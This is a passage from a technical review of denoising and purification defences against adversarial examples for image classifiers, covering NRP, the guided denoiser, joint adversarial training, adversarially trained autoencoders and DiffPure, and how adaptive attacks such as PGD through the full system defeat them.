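The best evidence for the method is that the purifier undid most of the damage on all three tasks. The detection test was a new task for the purifier, but its pictures came from MS-COCO, as the training pictures did. The classification test used both a new task and a different picture collection.

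The purifier also lowered the scores on clean pictures, by 2.2 points in classification and 5.5 points in the other two tasks. The protected model now receives altered pictures, and the detector evidently does worse on them. This weakens the argument of Anand and Garg (2021), in *Recent Advancements in Self-Supervised Paradigms for Visual Feature Representation*, that working on the input avoids losing accuracy because the model's parameters stay the same.

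### An attacker who knows about the purifier

Naseer and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows that the purifier is in place and has its training data and method, but not the purifier itself. They trained two substitute purifiers of different designs and joined each to a ResNet-152. They used BPDA, the approximation also used on ARN, to run the translation-invariant DIM attack through the combination, and tested the resulting pictures on six classifiers protected by the real purifier.

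The attacks succeeded between 16.1% and 29.7% of the time. Without the purifier, ordinary DIM attacks from the same ResNet succeeded between 47.7% and 77.9% of the time. The paper reports this as a relative gain of 74% for one classifier and 66% for another.

On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, this attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the attacker ignored the purifier, and 16.1% and 18.8% of the time in the two versions where the attacker knew about it. Knowing about the defence gave the attacker almost no advantage, which suggests that the substitutes were a poor guide to the real purifier. The attacker also had to use a different classifier from the target. As with ARN, the test did not include a substitute of the same design.

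The supplement reports a test with the real purifier in the attack. The test adds random noise to each picture before purification, and the attacker runs ten steps of targeted PGD, again with BPDA. Accuracy on ImageNet was about 63%, compared with 55.7% for an adversarially trained ResNet-152. The attack is weak because ten steps is few and, as with ARN, BPDA's approximation is unnecessary. The noise also makes each gradient less reliable unless the attacker averages over many runs. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers were easier to fool under direct attack with the purifier than without it.

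### Which costs remain

The method needs no access to the target model, which is useful for protecting a model that people can run but not inspect, or several models at once. It also needs no new training set for each task, at least when the pictures are similar. The reduction in labelling is limited, because the guided denoiser needed no human labels either, and the method still depends on the ImageNet labels used to train its feature extractor.

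Every example still requires repeated gradient calculations. Naseer and colleagues ran up to 100 steps when they tested the perturbations as an attack. Using that many in training would take 100 gradient evaluations per example, compared with 48 for all seven attacked copies of a picture in the guided denoiser's ImageNet corpus. Each evaluation takes less computation, though, because it stops partway through VGG. Since VGG does not change, a defender could compute the examples once and store them, but the published procedure makes new ones for every batch.

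Training the denoiser took 28 hours on four GPUs (112 GPU-hours), compared with 52 hours on 128 GPUs (6,656 GPU-hours) for the adversarially trained ResNet-152. The ResNet-152 figure includes learning to classify.

The purifier may also need new training pictures when the images it has to clean change. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, describe NRP and similar defences as closely tied to specific datasets. That seems too strong for photographs, because a purifier trained on MS-COCO worked on ImageNet. But the 2021 white-box comparison used a smaller version of the purifier for CIFAR-10 pictures, which are much smaller.

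### Later versions and newer attacks

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, used a similar method but multiplied each feature by the weight that the classifier gives it for the predicted class, so the attack concentrates on features that affect the decision. The method needs no human labels, but it does need a classifier with suitable classes, which makes it less independent than NRP. In the main test, the target model had the same VGG-19 design as the model that supplied the features.

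Their denoiser, CAFD, has the same type of network as the guided denoiser, which they trained on Carlini-Wagner examples for comparison. On CIFAR-10, the error on untargeted PGD was 12.79% with CAFD and 46.87% with the guided denoiser. On the untargeted spatial attack, CAFD was only slightly better, with an error of 18.19% compared with 19.96%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, CAFD halved the error on the spatial attack, from 40.43% to 19.92%. Training on examples made from features can help against a different kind of attack, but not reliably.

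CAFD also worked with classifiers that had not supplied the features. Its error on PGD was 18.86% with a ResNet-50 and 20.18% with a Wide-ResNet. CAFD was trained on perturbations of ε = 8, and its accuracy stayed reasonably high until about ε = 12, then fell sharply. When the attacker had the denoiser and ran PGD or DDN through both the denoiser and the classifier, CAFD's error was between 93% and 95%.

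NRP has also become less effective against transferred attacks as those attacks have improved. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) attacked it with perturbations made without labels, using autoencoders trained on a limited number of images, and fooled the protected classifiers more often than earlier methods did. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports a success rate above 86.5% against NRP, whereas the strongest attack in the 2020 tests reached 31.9%. The 2020 and 2024 tests may have used different source and target classifiers, so the gap between these figures is not an exact measure of the improvement. The 2024 attack did not need access to the purifier.

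## An attack on the denoiser and classifier together

Liao and colleagues released the code and trained weights of their guided denoiser, so other researchers could test it against an attacker who has both the denoiser and the classifier. Two teams did this in early 2018, and both reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

### From 75% to 0%

Athalye and Carlini tested two defences from CVPR 2018, a computer-vision conference, including the guided denoiser. They joined the denoiser to its classifier and ran PGD through the pair on ImageNet pictures with ε = 4, without adapting the attack to this defence in any other way. Accuracy fell to 0%. They also ran a targeted version, which had to make the system return a wrong label they had picked at random beforehand. It succeeded on every picture.

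Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) had already reported the same collapse at half that budget in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They first repeated the oblivious test, building the attacks on the classifier alone, and then ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together.

| Test of the guided denoiser on ImageNet | Networks used to build the attack | ε | Accuracy |
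|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Classifiers without the denoiser | 4 | 75.2% |
| Uesato and colleagues | Classifier without the denoiser | 2 | 75% |
| Uesato and colleagues | Denoiser and classifier together | 2 | 0% |
| Athalye and Carlini | Denoiser and classifier together | 4 | 0% |

The 75.2% and the 0% at ε = 4 may not come from exactly the same system. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, based their copy of the defence on the one Athalye and Carlini had attacked, and measured 79.1% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 76.2% in the original paper. The model or the choice of pictures could explain the difference. But the two figures from Uesato and colleagues are just as far apart, and both come from a single replication.

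### Why ordinary PGD was enough

Pixel deflection, the other defence that Athalye and Carlini tested, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result. It is hard to attack because the replacement step has no useful gradient and its output changes at random from one run to the next. Athalye and Carlini needed BPDA to get past that step, and they counted a targeted attack as successful only if the system gave the chosen label in nine runs out of ten. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

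The guided denoiser has neither property. It always gives the same output for the same picture, and every operation in it is differentiable, so the denoiser and classifier together are simply a longer neural network. If J is the classifier's loss and D(x) is the perturbation that the denoiser predicts for picture x, the loss of the whole system is J(x − D(x), y). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the input is

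(I − D′(x))ᵀ · g

Here g is the classifier's gradient at the denoised picture, I is the identity matrix, and D′(x) is the matrix describing how the predicted perturbation changes with each pixel value. Standard software computes this product automatically. Training the guided denoiser already sends an error signal back through Inception v3 and into the denoiser's weights, so the attacker only has to continue it to the input pixels.

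An oblivious attacker uses the classifier's gradient at the undenoised picture and leaves out the first factor. Every attack in the guided denoiser's training corpus was of this kind. Liao and colleagues made the corpus before training the denoiser, so it could not include attacks on the finished pair, whose gradient depends on the denoiser's trained weights.

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking of any robustness test whether it would find adversarial examples if they existed. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as

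obscurity = true adversarial risk − risk measured with that attack

The true risk is the average loss when every picture has the worst perturbation within the budget. If each error counts as a loss of 1, this is the error rate under a perfect attack. It usually cannot be computed, but the error rate under any stronger attack is a lower bound on it. The guided denoiser's error rate was 25% in the oblivious test and 100% under the attack on the pair. Its obscurity to the oblivious attack was therefore 75 points, the largest gap among the five defences examined.

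An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had the smallest gap. It scored 47% against PGD at ε = 8. Uesato and colleagues also attacked it with SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs at slightly different inputs. SPSA found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of the pictures, though this does not prove that 47% is the true figure.

### A two-pixel example

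A two-pixel picture shows how a denoiser can look perfect in an oblivious test and still fail. Suppose the clean picture is (1, −1) and the classifier computes the score 2x₁ + x₂, where a positive score gives the correct label. The clean picture scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the classifier labels it correctly.

Both weights are positive, so an attacker who sees only the classifier lowers both pixels by ε, moving the picture along the direction (1, 1). The score becomes

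2(1 − ε) + (−1 − ε) = 1 − 3ε

and the attack succeeds once ε exceeds 1/3.

Now put a denoiser in front that projects every picture onto the line through (1, −1):

x̂ = ((x₁ − x₂)/2) · (1, −1)

Lowering both pixels by the same amount leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged, so the denoiser returns (1, −1) however large ε is. If all the clean pictures lay on this line, and the training corpus contained only attacks along (1, 1), the denoiser would have zero training error.

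The score of the whole system is (x₁ − x₂)/2, which has a different gradient. An attacker who knows about the denoiser lowers the first pixel by ε and raises the second by ε. This moves the picture parallel to (1, −1), so it stays on the line and the denoiser does not remove the change. The score falls to 1 − ε, and the attack succeeds once ε exceeds 1.

| Direction of the attack | Budget needed against the classifier alone | Budget needed against denoiser and classifier |
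|---|---|---|
| Along (1, 1) | More than 1/3 | No budget is enough |
| Along (1, −1) | More than 1 | More than 1 |

The denoiser helps, since the attacker now needs three times the budget. But someone who tested it with only the first attack would conclude that its robustness was unlimited.

The example explains why the attacker changes direction, but it does not reproduce the full collapse on ImageNet, where the real denoiser gave no visible protection even at ε = 2. One likely reason is that the toy denoiser leaves the attacker only one direction. The guided denoiser has to preserve the fine detail of a photograph with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so many small changes can still get through and add up in the classifier.

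We also can't tell from the 0% figures whether the guided denoiser made the attack slightly harder or slightly easier, because in another of Uesato and colleagues' tests, PGD reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier to 0% at ε = 2 too. Finding out would require comparing the smallest successful perturbations with and without the denoiser, as Gu and Rigazio did for their autoencoders.

### The dispute over oblivious attacks

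The two sides disagreed about which attackers a defence should stop. Liao and colleagues argued that defences against black-box attacks are more desirable because white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems. They acknowledged, however, that their own "white-box" tests were oblivious.

Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attacks "is not useful". Carlini had helped define the category, and they explained that it was meant to describe an extremely weak attacker, so that a defence that failed even against that attacker would look especially poor. Many earlier defences already withstood such attacks. They argued that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it. Even in the usual black-box setting, the attacker may know what kind of defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters.

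Liao and colleagues are right that an attacker's access can be limited, since a company can keep its models on its own servers. But their main test assumed an unusual attacker who has the classifier's weights and does not suspect that there is a denoiser. A determined attacker would soon notice that attacks which fool the classifier alone fail on the real system.

Uesato and colleagues took a more moderate view. They called much of the reported progress against white-box attacks illusory, but credited the guided denoiser with real progress against attackers who have no access to the model and do not know which defence it uses, as in the 2017 competition. Researchers still use the denoiser to test attacks of this kind. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) includes it among five defences tested against adversarial examples built on a substitute classifier.

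### How much protection secrecy gives

Keeping a denoiser secret prevents an attacker from computing the gradient of the whole system directly. The attacker can still craft a perturbation against the classifier alone and hope that it survives denoising. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, measured how completely a denoiser must remove the perturbation to stop this attack.

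They attacked 10,000 ImageNet images using a ResNet-152 with 79% accuracy on clean images. Since they had made the perturbations themselves, they could remove a chosen share of each one without damaging the image, which no real denoiser can do. For FGSM at ε = 4 and ε = 8, removing a random half of the perturbation hardly changed accuracy. Removing 80% at ε = 8 raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%.

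They also tried removing parts of the perturbation in other ways. In one experiment, they split PGD perturbations into one band of coarse patterns and three bands of fine detail. At ε = 8, removing only the coarse band gave 2% accuracy, and removing any one fine band gave 0%. Accuracy recovered to 70% only when they removed the coarse band and two of the fine ones. In another experiment, they passed the clean and attacked pictures through the first half of an autoencoder and erased part of the difference between the two results. Erasing 75% of the difference brought accuracy to about 48%.

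Keeping a denoiser secret therefore helps little if it leaves much of the perturbation behind, because an attacker can succeed without knowing the denoiser exists. Niu and colleagues found this for several published defences by attacking the ResNet-152 alone, using PGD at ε = 4. Pixel deflection scored 19.2%, Naseer and colleagues' purifier 23.8% and JPEG compression 45.5%, although all three scored about 75% on clean pictures.

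Their experiments removed parts of the perturbation at random, whereas the guided denoiser learns which parts affect the classifier. The guided denoiser, which they did not test, reached 75.2% in the oblivious tests, so a denoiser can do much better than random removal. Keeping the guided denoiser secret would make a real difference against an attacker who has only the classifier.

Niu and colleagues proposed their own defence, which compresses the picture's features and rebuilds the picture from them. They gave the attacker full access to it and reported 58.7% accuracy at ε = 4, almost the same as the 59.0% under the oblivious attack. This is only weak evidence that knowing about the defence doesn't help an attacker, because the attack aimed for randomly chosen labels, which is harder than causing any error. The defence also pushes many of its internal values close to −1 or 1 with a function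 that is nearly flat there, so the gradients may have been too small to guide PGD.

An attacker can also work without gradients. Li and colleagues attacked the guided denoiser and classifier using only the class probabilities the system returned. Their method starts with a bell-shaped distribution of possible changes to the picture, draws 300 samples, and submits the resulting pictures to the system. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the samples that brought the system closest to an error, and repeats. With a budget of 0.031, or about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of pictures.

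The standard settings allow up to 600 rounds, or 180,000 queries for one picture. Limiting queries or returning only the final label would make this attack much harder, but hiding the denoiser's weights would not if the service still answered unlimited queries with full probabilities.

The remaining option is to train or download a similar denoiser and attack that instead. Li and colleagues found some evidence that keeping a defence secret helps. Most of the adversarial examples they built against one defended CIFAR-10 network failed on networks with different defences. Their test did not include the guided denoiser.

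More recent results are worse for defenders when the substitute resembles the hidden defence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, put eight purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50, including simple filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models. PGD attacks on the classifier alone, at ε = 4, succeeded about 16% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues then built attacks through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model, without using any of the eight targets. These succeeded about 79% of the time, and between 58.0% and 96.2% on each purifier. (The published averages, 25.7% and 80.4%, also include the classifier with no purifier.)

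The attacker in this test had the right classifier, and the guided denoiser was not among the targets. Attacks that used the fast diffusion model as the substitute succeeded 63.6% of the time against DiffPure, one of the diffusion purifiers, compared with 7.4% for attacks that used a simple averaging filter. Keeping the weights secret therefore offers little protection if the attacker can download a purifier that works similarly.

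## Training the denoiser on attacks against the whole system

Accuracy with the guided denoiser fell to 0% under an attack on the whole system. Every attack in its training set had targeted the classifier alone, so the obvious remedy is to train on attacks against the denoiser and classifier together. Zhou and colleagues did this in their 2021 work on joint adversarial training, after they noticed a more serious fault in the older denoisers. Adding one to a classifier that could already resist attacks made that classifier easier to fool.

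### Denoisers that weaken a robust classifier

The 2018 tests could not have revealed this fault because PGD alone reduces an ordinary classifier's accuracy to about 0%, and a denoiser can't lower it further. Zhou and colleagues instead used adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifiers. They trained the main one with TRADES, which penalises differences between the classifier's predictions for a clean picture and its attacked copy.

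This classifier had an accuracy of 44.10% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Accuracy fell to 17.36% when the guided denoiser was placed in front of it and the attack targeted both networks. Zhou and colleagues called this the robustness degradation effect.

They then put the same denoisers, without retraining, in front of three other robust classifiers. One was trained with the standard adversarial method of Mądry and colleagues, one with MMA, which pushes the decision boundary away from each training picture, and one with MART, which gives extra weight to pictures the classifier gets wrong.

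| Denoiser | TRADES classifier, AutoAttack | Standard classifier, PGD | MMA classifier, PGD | MART classifier, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.10% | 43.29% | 43.56% | 48.54% |
| APE-GAN | 16.35% | 27.35% | 29.02% | 34.34% |
| Guided denoiser | 17.36% | 7.86% | 9.09% | 10.97% |
| NRP | 18.51% | 13.71% | 16.56% | 21.32% |

The denoisers changed the last three classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures by less than one percentage point, so a test on clean pictures would not have exposed the problem.

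The guided denoiser's score of 17.36% under AutoAttack is probably too high. With the same classifier, it scored 13.84% under ordinary PGD and 12.66% under PGD with a different loss. AutoAttack includes PGD and counts a picture as misclassified if any of its attacks succeeds, so the AutoAttack score should be no higher than the PGD scores.

Other purification methods can also weaken a robust classifier, though usually by much less. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine defences that run extra computation on each incoming picture. Four of them reduced the accuracy of the underlying robust classifier by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Three of those four alter the picture, and the other adapts the model.

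The nine also included the anti-adversary layer of Alfarra and colleagues, who had reported 79.2% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues reduced this to 66.6% with an attack that sees only the predicted labels, and the classifier scored the same 66.6% without the layer.

### Two proposed causes

Zhou and colleagues blamed the training examples and the denoiser's own instability. The stored training examples maximise J(T(x*), y), where J is the classification loss, T is the classifier, x* is the adversarial picture and y is its correct label. This loss does not involve the denoiser, P. An attack on the whole system maximises J(T(P(x*)), y), so its result changes whenever training changes P. Zhou and colleagues called the resulting pictures "full adversarial examples".

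The other cause is that a denoiser is a neural network whose output an attacker can disturb. Zhou and colleagues attacked a full system with PGD and measured distance from the clean pictures by adding up the absolute pixel differences. The denoiser increased the attacked pictures' average distance from 7.51 to 18.68.

A denoiser could do harm by amplifying the attacker's perturbation. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to tolerate any change of up to ε per pixel. If the attacker makes a change within that limit and the denoiser amplifies it beyond ε, the classifier receives a larger perturbation than any it trained on.

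The distances alone are weak evidence for this. Liao and colleagues had already found that the logit-guided denoiser adds pixel noise even when it restores the correct label. A better test would measure how much the denoiser's output changes when the attack is added to a clean picture.

### Retraining the old denoisers

To test the first explanation, Zhou and colleagues retrained the guided denoiser and APE-GAN on 40-step PGD attacks against the full system, keeping each denoiser's original loss. They then attacked the retrained denoisers, each placed in front of the TRADES classifier and the standard one.

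Training on attacks against the whole system made both denoisers considerably more robust than training on attacks against the classifier alone, but the classifiers still did better with no denoiser.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the loss also had to account for attacks on the denoiser. The experiment does not prove this, because the retrained denoisers kept both their old architectures and their old losses. For the guided denoiser, the next method changed both the architecture and the loss, since it used the network from NRP.

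### The JATP algorithm

Joint adversarial training based pre-processing (JATP) starts with an adversarially trained classifier and keeps its weights fixed. The denoiser is the NRP network with only three of its basic blocks.

1. The program takes a batch of clean, labelled pictures.
2. It attacks the current denoiser and classifier together. The attack pushes the features of the attacked picture as far as possible from those of the clean one, within ε = 8, at the last convolutional layer of the classifier's third block.
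3. The denoiser processes the attacked pictures, and the program measures how far the results are from the clean originals. This is the pixel loss.
4. The classifier processes the denoised pictures, and the program computes an adversarial loss from its predictions and features.
5. The program adds the losses and adjusts only the denoiser's weights.
6. It discards the attacked pictures and builds new ones for the next batch.

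NRP also trains on feature attacks, but it builds them on a fixed VGG network, whereas JATP's attack goes through the denoiser.

The pixel loss is

L_pix = ‖P(x*) − x‖₂

The adversarial loss has two terms. One is a stricter form of the usual classification loss:

L_BCE = −log p_y − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k)

Here p_k is the probability that the classifier gives to class k for the denoised picture, and y is the correct class. The second logarithm penalises a high probability for the most likely wrong class. Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.6. If the most likely wrong class gets 0.3, the loss is 0.87. If it gets only 0.1 because the rest is spread over other classes, the loss is 0.62. The ordinary classification loss would be 0.51 in both cases.

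The other term, L_FSM, is the mean squared difference between the classifier's features for the denoised attacked picture and for the denoised clean one. It directly penalises a denoiser whose output shifts under attack. The complete loss is

L = average of [ L_BCE + 5 · L_FSM · (1 − q_y) ] + 3 · L_pix

where q_y is the probability that the system gives to the correct class for the clean picture. The factor 1 − q_y concentrates training on the harder pictures. If q_y is 0.95, the weight on L_FSM is 0.25, and if q_y is 0.4, it is 3.

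When Zhou and colleagues removed either adversarial term, robustness fell considerably. Removing the pixel loss mainly reduced the denoiser's ability to protect classifiers it had not been trained with.

### Level with the classifier alone

With the TRADES classifier, JATP scored 43.25% under AutoAttack, about 25 points higher than the best older denoiser but 0.85 points lower than the classifier alone.

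Zhou and colleagues also placed the trained denoiser in front of the other three classifiers. In another experiment, they trained a new denoiser while also updating the classifier, then placed only that denoiser in front of the same three classifiers. This version is labelled JATP′ in the table. The DLR attack is PGD with a loss based on differences between logits, and FWA is a Wasserstein attack.

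| Classifier | Attack | No denoiser | JATP | JATP′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | PGD | 43.29% | 41.65% | 43.89% |
| Standard | DLR | 43.27% | 42.75% | 42.99% |
| Standard | FWA | 24.39% | 22.07% | 24.86% |
| MMA | PGD | 43.56% | 41.73% | 42.82% |
| MMA | DLR | 42.60% | 40.89% | 41.64% |
| MMA | FWA | 21.97% | 19.29% | 19.82% |
| MART | PGD | 48.54% | 46.75% | 48.29% |
| MART | DLR | 44.90% | 43.29% | 45.00% |
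| MART | FWA | 34.28% | 31.54% | 35.04% |

JATP was worse than no denoiser in all nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. JATP′ was better than no denoiser in four, by at most 0.8 points, but with the MMA classifier it was worse under every attack.

Against these attacks, JATP does slightly worse than using no denoiser, as the "no denoiser" column shows. Zhou and colleagues accurately describe their results as mitigating the degradation effect, but in their tables they mark JATP or JATP′ as the most successful pre-processing defence without comparing it with using no denoiser. In these tests, JATP helped only on clean pictures, where it added between 0.3 and 1.3 points with the three classifiers above.

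### The autoencoders of 2019

JATP's classifiers were already robust, so its results are weak evidence of how much the same kind of training could help an ordinary classifier. Two teams had tried it with ordinary classifiers in 2019.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, took a classifier trained only on clean pictures, fixed its weights, and placed an autoencoder in front. They then solved the contest that Mądry and colleagues had set up for classifiers, except that the outer part adjusts the autoencoder's weights φ:

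min over φ of the average of [ max over δ of J(T(P(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(P(x), x) ]

D measures how much the autoencoder changes a clean picture. They set λ to 0 for MNIST and 1 for CIFAR-10, where the autoencoder was a U-net like the one in the guided denoiser.

On MNIST, the autoencoder and classifier together scored 94.8% against PGD attacks on the combined system. In the same test, the guided denoiser scored 1.3% and an adversarially trained classifier scored 97.2%. The CIFAR-10 results were less impressive.

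| CIFAR-10 test | Ordinary classifier | With guided denoiser | With adversarially trained autoencoder | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.2% | 83.3% | 63.5% | 71.1% |
| FGSM on the full system | 22.6% | 18.1% | 50.8% | 52.1% |
| PGD on the full system | 10.4% | 9.7% | 43.6% | 48.2% |

The autoencoder gave real protection against an attacker who knew about it, unlike the guided denoiser. But it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 26 points, a larger drop than adversarial training caused. Under PGD it was 4.6 points less robust than adversarial training, though Li and colleagues describe the two as on a par. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different limit on the perturbation, reduced the accuracy of both defences to almost zero on CIFAR-10.

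In *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019) wanted a single autoencoder that could defend several classifiers. They used three ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, picked one at random from time to time during training, and updated the autoencoder on ten-step PGD attacks against the autoencoder and that classifier together. For comparison, they trained each classifier adversarially on its own. The PGD tests below used 20 steps and ten restarts at ε = 8.

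| Classifier | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, shared autoencoder | PGD, adversarial training | PGD, shared autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.49% | 80.06% | 45.89% | 45.34% |
| VGG-19 | 71.95% | 78.22% | 39.73% | 42.94% |
| Small convolutional network | 69.48% | 79.60% | 36.40% | 45.16% |

One autoencoder matched adversarial training on the strongest classifier and beat it on the other two. Vaishnavi and colleagues claim average gains of 8.20 points on clean pictures and 6.17 under attack, but the gains in these results average 5.0 and 3.8 points across all three classifiers.

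The small network's improvement is probably due more to the autoencoder than to the network. With the autoencoder in front, all three systems scored between 42.9% and 45.3% under PGD, although the classifiers differ a lot in strength. The autoencoder may be doing much of the robust classification itself and encoding the result in a form the classifier can use. On MNIST, an autoencoder trained with only the classification loss produced pictures that people could not recognise as digits, but the classifier still labelled 90.44% of them correctly under PGD.

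Such pictures are of little use to any other classifier. With a classifier that was not used in training, this MNIST autoencoder scored 11.85% under PGD. Adding a pixel loss raised accuracy to 85.33%, which agrees with what Zhou and colleagues later found when they removed the pixel loss from their own method. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the pixel loss raised accuracy with a classifier not used in training from 22.54% to 49.67%, still below the 61.28% from adversarial training.

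On CIFAR-10, Vaishnavi and colleagues could not protect an unfamiliar classifier at all. JATP did transfer on that dataset, but its test was much easier because all the classifiers were adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks.

Most of the PGD results above for CIFAR-10 lie between about 42% and 49%, whether researchers applied this kind of training to the classifier, the autoencoder, or a denoiser in front of a robust classifier. The exceptions are VGG-19 and the small network, which scored only 39.73% and 36.40% after adversarial training. The attacks and networks differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They suggest that the training gives similar robustness whichever network is trained, provided that network is strong enough, and that training a second network this way adds little.

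### The cost of fresh examples

A stored set of adversarial examples, like the one used to train the guided denoiser, no longer works when the attack targets the denoiser as well as the classifier. An example that fools the current weights may be harmless after a few updates, so the training program has to generate new adversarial examples for every batch.

Li and colleagues trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with ten-step PGD, typically for 30 to 50 passes. One round of attacks on these pictures takes 450,000 gradient evaluations, while repeating it on every pass takes between 13.5 and 22.5 million. Each evaluation has to go through both the autoencoder and the classifier.

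A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to the one that updates the weights, so training takes about 11 times as long as it would on clean pictures. Li and colleagues put the usual overhead of adversarial training at 10 to 30 times, depending on the attack, and *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* puts it at about nine times. Training only the denoiser does not avoid this overhead, since most of the computation is in the attack.

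The defender also can't add a new attack method by running it once and storing the results with the old pictures, because the attack must run throughout training. JATP and both of the 2019 autoencoders need labelled pictures because their losses use the correct label, whereas the logit-guided denoiser could learn from unlabelled ones.

The remaining potential advantage of a denoiser trained this way is that several classifiers can share it. Vaishnavi and colleagues protected three classifiers with one autoencoder, where adversarial training would have needed three separate runs. For a single classifier, training the denoiser takes about as much computation as adversarial training, and running it adds computation to every prediction.

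Adversarial training has also become much more demanding since 2019. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier listed in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* scored 73.71% under AutoAttack after training for 10,000 epochs with 500 million artificial pictures. CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training pictures. If denoisers gain robustness in the same way as classifiers, they may need a similar amount of data.

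### Purifiers that improve on robust classifiers

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, reduced the training required by starting with a pre-trained purifier. Their main version adds Gaussian noise to a picture, hides random patches, and uses a generator to rebuild it. They fine-tuned the generator on FGSM examples made by attacking the full system, while keeping the classifier fixed. The loss combined the generator's original loss with the classification loss on the rebuilt picture.

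Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the purifier with an ordinary Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8 from 59.57% to 72.85%. The best adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture in their comparison scored 65.24%. They also combined the purifier with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and reported higher robust accuracy, though accuracy on clean images fell. Their result is better than JATP's, but the evidence for it is less secure.

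They tested robustness on only 512 pictures, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The random noise and patches also make the gradient harder to estimate. In their ResNet-18 tests they used BPDA and treated the purifier's gradient as 1, which weakens the attack for the same reason as in the tests of ARN and NRP. With random patches alone, the fine-tuned system in those tests scored 36.72% against 20 steps of PGD and 39.45% against 1,000 steps, which looks suspicious because so many extra steps should have done more damage.

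Fine-tuning clearly helped in some form, because the same system scored 0% under both attacks without it. But it is practical only for fairly lightweight purifiers. Generating 1,000 pictures and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with the generator and 144 minutes with a diffusion model, about 140 times as long.

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* trains the classifier instead of the front end, which has no trained weights. The front end adds Gaussian noise and then repeatedly applies a bilateral filter, which smooths a picture while keeping its sharp edges. Adversarial training runs through the front end and the classifier together.

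A Wide ResNet-28-10 trained for 2,400 epochs scored 64.40% under AutoAttack without the front end and 73.08% with it. Because the noise changes on every run, a fairer test averages the attack's gradients over many runs. Under that test, the model with the front end scored 70.9%, still 6.5 points higher than without it. Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 90.12% to 90.52%.

The advantage was smaller for the largest network. With the front end, it scored 74.32% under ordinary AutoAttack, just above the leading classifier's 73.71%, but 73.00% under the averaged attack. The researchers suspect that the filter hides some gradients from the attacker, especially at larger budgets. They therefore designed an attack that leaves out the noise and works on the filtered images. Under this attack, the front end still improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the standard budget.

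A front end can therefore improve a robust classifier's accuracy when the classifier is trained to work with it. But the defender then has to retrain the classifier, which a separate denoiser was meant to avoid.

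## Diffusion purifiers trained on clean images, and the return of adversarial examples

Training a denoiser on attacks against the whole system requires attacking that system again for every batch. In 2022, Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, a purifier that needs no attacks for training. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns from clean pictures and random noise.

The training program takes a picture x, chooses a step t from 1 to 1,000, and mixes in Gaussian noise z:

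x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so the image fades as the noise grows. A network takes x_t and t and outputs an estimate of the noise, z_θ. Its loss is the squared error, ‖z − z_θ(x_t, t)‖². Computing this loss requires no classifier, label or attack.

A diffusion model generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure starts from the incoming picture instead. On CIFAR-10, it adds the noise of step 100, then uses the same model to remove noise step by step until it reaches step 0. The added noise is meant to overwhelm the adversarial perturbation, so that the model removes both together.

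### How much noise to add

On the usual schedule, ᾱ_t is about 0.90 at step 100. Relative to pixel values from 0 to 255, the noise in each pixel then has a standard deviation of about 43, much larger than a perturbation with ε = 8.

In the direction the attacker chose, the perturbation is about ten times as large as the noise. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a perturbation that moves each of them by 8 has a total length of 8 × √3072, or about 443. Gaussian noise spreads equally over all directions, and its typical size in the direction of the perturbation is 43.

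Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, make a similar argument about distributions. DiffPure assumes that, once noise is added, attacked pictures are close enough to clean ones for the same network to restore both, but the two often still differ noticeably. More noise brings them closer but destroys more of the picture. As Li and colleagues increased the number of noising steps, accuracy under attack rose steadily and accuracy on clean pictures fell.

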